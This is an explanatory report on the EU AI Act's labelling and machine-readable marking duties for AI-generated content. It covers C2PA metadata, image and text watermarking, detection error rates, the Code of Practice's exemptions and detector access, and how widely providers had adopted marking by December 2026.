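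The broadcasters warned in the joint letter that viewers will stop noticing labels if they see them on large amounts of harmless content. Lewis Silkin notes that fraudsters won't label their fakes, so once people are used to labels, some may take an unlabelled fake for the real thing. More consistent labelling by honest companies could make this worse. Both points count against ICTRecht's blanket advice on marketing materials, though the second also counts against a narrower duty.

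Dutch and Belgian media companies have written their own guidelines on when images, audio and video need a label. The public broadcaster NPO, DPG Media, Mediahuis and Talpa presented them jointly in September 2026, van der Ceelen (2026) reports in *Mediapartijen maken afspraken over transparantie bij AI* ("Media companies agree on transparency about AI"). The guidelines distinguish news from genres such as entertainment and fiction, and advise makers on when content is a deepfake, which logo to use and when a spoken message is necessary. In principle, technical improvements need no label if they don't change the content, meaning or context of a production.

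That is close to the Commission's exemption for minor edits, so it should be fairly safe to follow. A shared rule also saves each newsroom from inventing one and makes viewers more likely to see similar labels on different channels. But the guidelines don't bind supervisors. The companies call them a starting point, to be developed with experience and feedback, and each company may disclose more.

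## Can AI output be marked so that software can detect it?

Yes, and marking images works fairly well as long as nobody tries to remove the mark. Text is much harder, because moderate editing can make the mark undetectable. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".

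The duty doesn't cover standard editing help or systems that don't substantially change the user's input. In slides on the draft Guidelines, the Austrian regulator RTR (2026) also excluded pure rankings, such as a music playlist, and text that machines send to each other.

ICTRecht stresses in the August post that AI output must be both marked and detectable, so a watermark without a detection tool is not enough. This follows from the word "and" in the Act. It makes sense, since the public can't use a watermark that only its maker can read. ICTRecht lists watermarks, metadata and cryptographic methods as options but doesn't say in the post how well any of them works. Engelfriet doesn't seem to have published a view on the technology either.

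### The four requirements

The provider's technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), a paper on Article 50(2), objects that the Act defines none of the four in a way that anyone could test. (The paper also says that the output needs a label people can understand, but paragraph 2 requires only the machine-readable mark.)

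The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives each requirement a meaning:

| Requirement | Meaning in the Code |
|---|---|
| Effective | People can access the detection result and understand it |
| Reliable | The detector makes few errors, on content of different lengths and kinds |
| Robust | Detection still works after compression, cropping, screenshots or paraphrasing, and withstands deliberate attacks |
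| Interoperable | Detection works across different companies' systems |

None of these has a numerical threshold. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates, but the Code doesn't say how low, and they may use their own internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Terms also vary: in a May 2026 study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) used "effectiveness" for how well a technique separates AI text from human text, which is close to what the Code calls reliability. A supervisor who wants to fine a provider for a weak watermark will have to argue about what was feasible, which the provider's engineers will usually know more about than the supervisor does.

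### Metadata and watermarks

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content, and it can include a note that AI made the picture. Anyone can alter a plain note, so the provider signs it cryptographically. Software can then check who issued the note and whether anyone has altered the signed content. Anthropic and OpenAI do this with C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use.

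The signature prevents forgery, but the metadata can still be removed. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) note in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A screenshot also loses the metadata, since it copies only what is on the screen.

An imperceptible watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it consists of tiny changes to the pixels that a detection algorithm can recognise. The provider can add them to the finished picture or build them in from the start. Many image generators begin with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so the provider can hide a pattern in that noise.

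Google DeepMind designed its SynthID watermark to survive screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. But a watermark holds less information than metadata, and people need the right detector to read it.

### One image, from prompt to post

Suppose a hotel's marketing department uses ChatGPT to make a picture of the hotel lobby. OpenAI attaches signed C2PA metadata and embeds a SynthID watermark. An employee crops the picture, adds the hotel's logo and exports it in another format, which may remove the metadata. The hotel then posts it on a social network that compresses the file and strips any remaining metadata.

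A guest who doubts the picture takes a screenshot and uploads it to OpenAI's public verification tool. The screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, but the tool will probably still find the watermark.

If the tool finds nothing, the guest has learned very little. OpenAI warns on its help page that cropping, compression and other edits can degrade the watermark. The picture may also have been made before marking began, or with another company's generator, which means the guest has to try that company's tool. Guests who suspect nothing won't check, so they depend on the hotel's visible label.

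### Why text is harder

Text that someone pastes into an email has no metadata, so detection depends on the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model writes one word at a time, choosing from several candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and the model normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. The text reads the same, but anyone who has the key can check whether the word choices match it.

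In a simplified version where the model always chooses between two equally good words, unmarked text would match the key about half the time by chance. Ten matches out of ten would happen by chance once in 1,024 texts, and twenty out of twenty about once in a million. The detector therefore needs many such choices, and short texts contain too few. Factual text and computer code also leave the model little freedom. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right.

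Editing makes OpenAI's text watermark much harder to detect. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, in OpenAI's tests, the detector caught about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (word fragments, roughly 150 words in total), with a target of 1% false alarms. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

The steep drop could be because OpenAI's method also relies on the preceding words, in which case each changed word also spoils the check on the next few. If the method uses the four preceding words, changing a quarter of the words at random would leave about 24% of the choices intact (0.75 to the fifth power).

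Suppose an editor checks 1,000 passages of this length, 100 of them written by ChatGPT. The detector flags about 80 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so about nine in ten flags are correct. If someone has changed a quarter of the words in the ChatGPT passages, the detector flags only 17 of them. At the same false-alarm rate, it still flags 9 of the other 900, so about a third of its flags are wrong.

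People's own writing can also end up with a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that this could happen to press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases. Two days later, Anthropic largely addressed the concern about cleaning up by explaining that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. A translation does carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. A detected watermark therefore shows that Claude was probably involved, but not that it was the author.

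### Two layers, and the exception for short text

For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, the Code requires signatories to use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique currently meets all four requirements. A screenshot removes the metadata but usually not the watermark. The advantage of metadata is that any compatible software can read it, without the company's own watermark detector.

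A provider may rely on a single technique if it can prove to the supervisor that the technique performs at least as well as a combination. Providers may also log their output or store fingerprints of it (compact descriptions that let them recognise it later), but only as a supplement.

Free-form text needs only the watermark, and text below the threshold of 200 tokens doesn't need even that. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, responded to critics who say that watermarks make AI writing worse. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). Anthropic saw no loss of quality in its internal tests.

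The exemption makes technical sense, but it leaves a large gap. Many product reviews and social media posts have fewer than 150 words, so someone could run a whole campaign of fake reviews using unmarked text.

### Who gets the detection tools?

The Code supports ICTRecht's point about detection. Signatories must offer a free detector for every marking technique they use, and the public must have access to it if they may see the content. If the tool is expensive to run, providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of requests, but they may never charge certain groups, including journalists, researchers and supervisors.

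The August post omits an important exception that lets providers restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, until the technology becomes more reliable. An ordinary reader who suspects an article is AI-generated may therefore have no way to check. Given OpenAI's error rates, the restriction is defensible, since a teacher with an open detector could easily accuse an honest student.

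Interoperability is the least developed of the four requirements. When the Code came out, only signed metadata had established standards, so signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. For example, they could build a shared detector or add a public signpost to the content that directs software to the right one. Until then, the hotel guest may have to try one company's tool after another. Fewer different watermarks would help, and Google is working with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

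### How many image generators mark their output?

The best measurement is from 2025, before the duty applied. Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University tested 50 widely used image generators. Ten came from companies that use their own models, 15 were apps that access models through another company's interface, ten were systems on the open-source platform Hugging Face, and 15 were apps that use other companies' models under their own name.

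The researchers generated at least two pictures with each system, one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to depict Trump, they asked for a picture of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then read the documentation and any available code, and ran the pictures through software that detects metadata and known watermarks.

They found machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Five of those marked only some of their images, so 14 (28%) marked all of them. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both and so came close to what the Code now specifies.

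The true share may have been higher, because the researchers could have missed a watermark whose maker neither disclosed it nor published a detector. This illustrates why ICTRecht insists on detection tools.

Nine systems (18%) put a visible label on their pictures, but five of them let users switch it off or pay to remove it. The other four (8%) offered neither option. These figures are a weaker measure of compliance because the labelling duty falls on deployers, who can add a label later.

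Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images, but apps built on such models often didn't. Many of these apps used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, so a robust watermark inside a few models would reach a large part of the market. Black Forest Labs has since signed the Code, but Stability AI was not on the 18 November list of signatories (European Commission, 2026). Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since the duty took effect, although the Maastricht team published its detection software.

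### What had providers done by 2 December 2026?

The November list has 103 signatories for the provider section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the information about what they have done since comes from their own announcements.

Anthropic had gone furthest with text. In early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for 19 models, including many from before August. In six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings for how the model picks words. Anybody can check files for free, but the text detector is open only to eligible organisations.

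OpenAI was already marking images and added audio in July. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that text followed in October for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, but that customers who build on OpenAI's models have to opt in. A company that sells a writing app built on such a model is the provider of that app, so it should switch the watermark on or arrange another one. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to the detector first.

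The law has made a difference here. OpenAI had dropped an earlier plan to watermark text after almost 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use it less, according to Search Engine Journal. A provider that marks its text loses fewer customers if its competitors have to do the same.

Meta has a tool for detecting images made with Meta AI, but *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) described it in July as a research demo. By the deadline, large providers had done a good deal to make AI output detectable, but there is no comparable evidence for the many small apps that did worst in the Maastricht study.

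### What a mark leaves open

Two days before the duties took effect, the German news site netzpolitik.org published a critical article about them, Rudl (2026), *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht* ("What the new AI labels achieve and what they don't"). In it, Raphael Fischer of TU Dortmund calls labelling a sensible building block. But he and the think tank interface both object that a label shows only whether AI was involved, which is also true of a watermark.

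Rudl adds that production increasingly mixes human and synthetic work, which makes it hard to say what counts as AI-made. Fischer also fears that users will have to learn a new system on every platform because the EU's icons are optional. The Commission doesn't seem to have replied. The Code's interoperability rules should reduce inconsistency for detection software, but they don't address differences between visible labels.

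### Providers outside the EU

ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) calls it "highly questionable" whether Chinese models such as DeepSeek or Kimi K2 "feel committed to the rules". The remark concerns the AI Office's supervision of companies that provide both a model and the system built on it, not watermarks. But DeepSeek is such a company, and Article 50(2) requires its chatbot's output to be marked, so the doubt reasonably extends to marking.

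The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, were not on the November list of signatories, and neither were the American companies xAI and Midjourney. Signing is voluntary, so a company's absence doesn't prove that it breaks the law. In the Maastricht study, only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face had a provider in an EU country. The AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of worldwide daily turnover, but collecting them from a company with no office or assets in the EU would be difficult.

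Models that anyone can download are even harder to control. If the watermark is added in a separate software step, a user who runs the model at home can delete it. For open-source systems, the Code only calls for providers to warn users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks.
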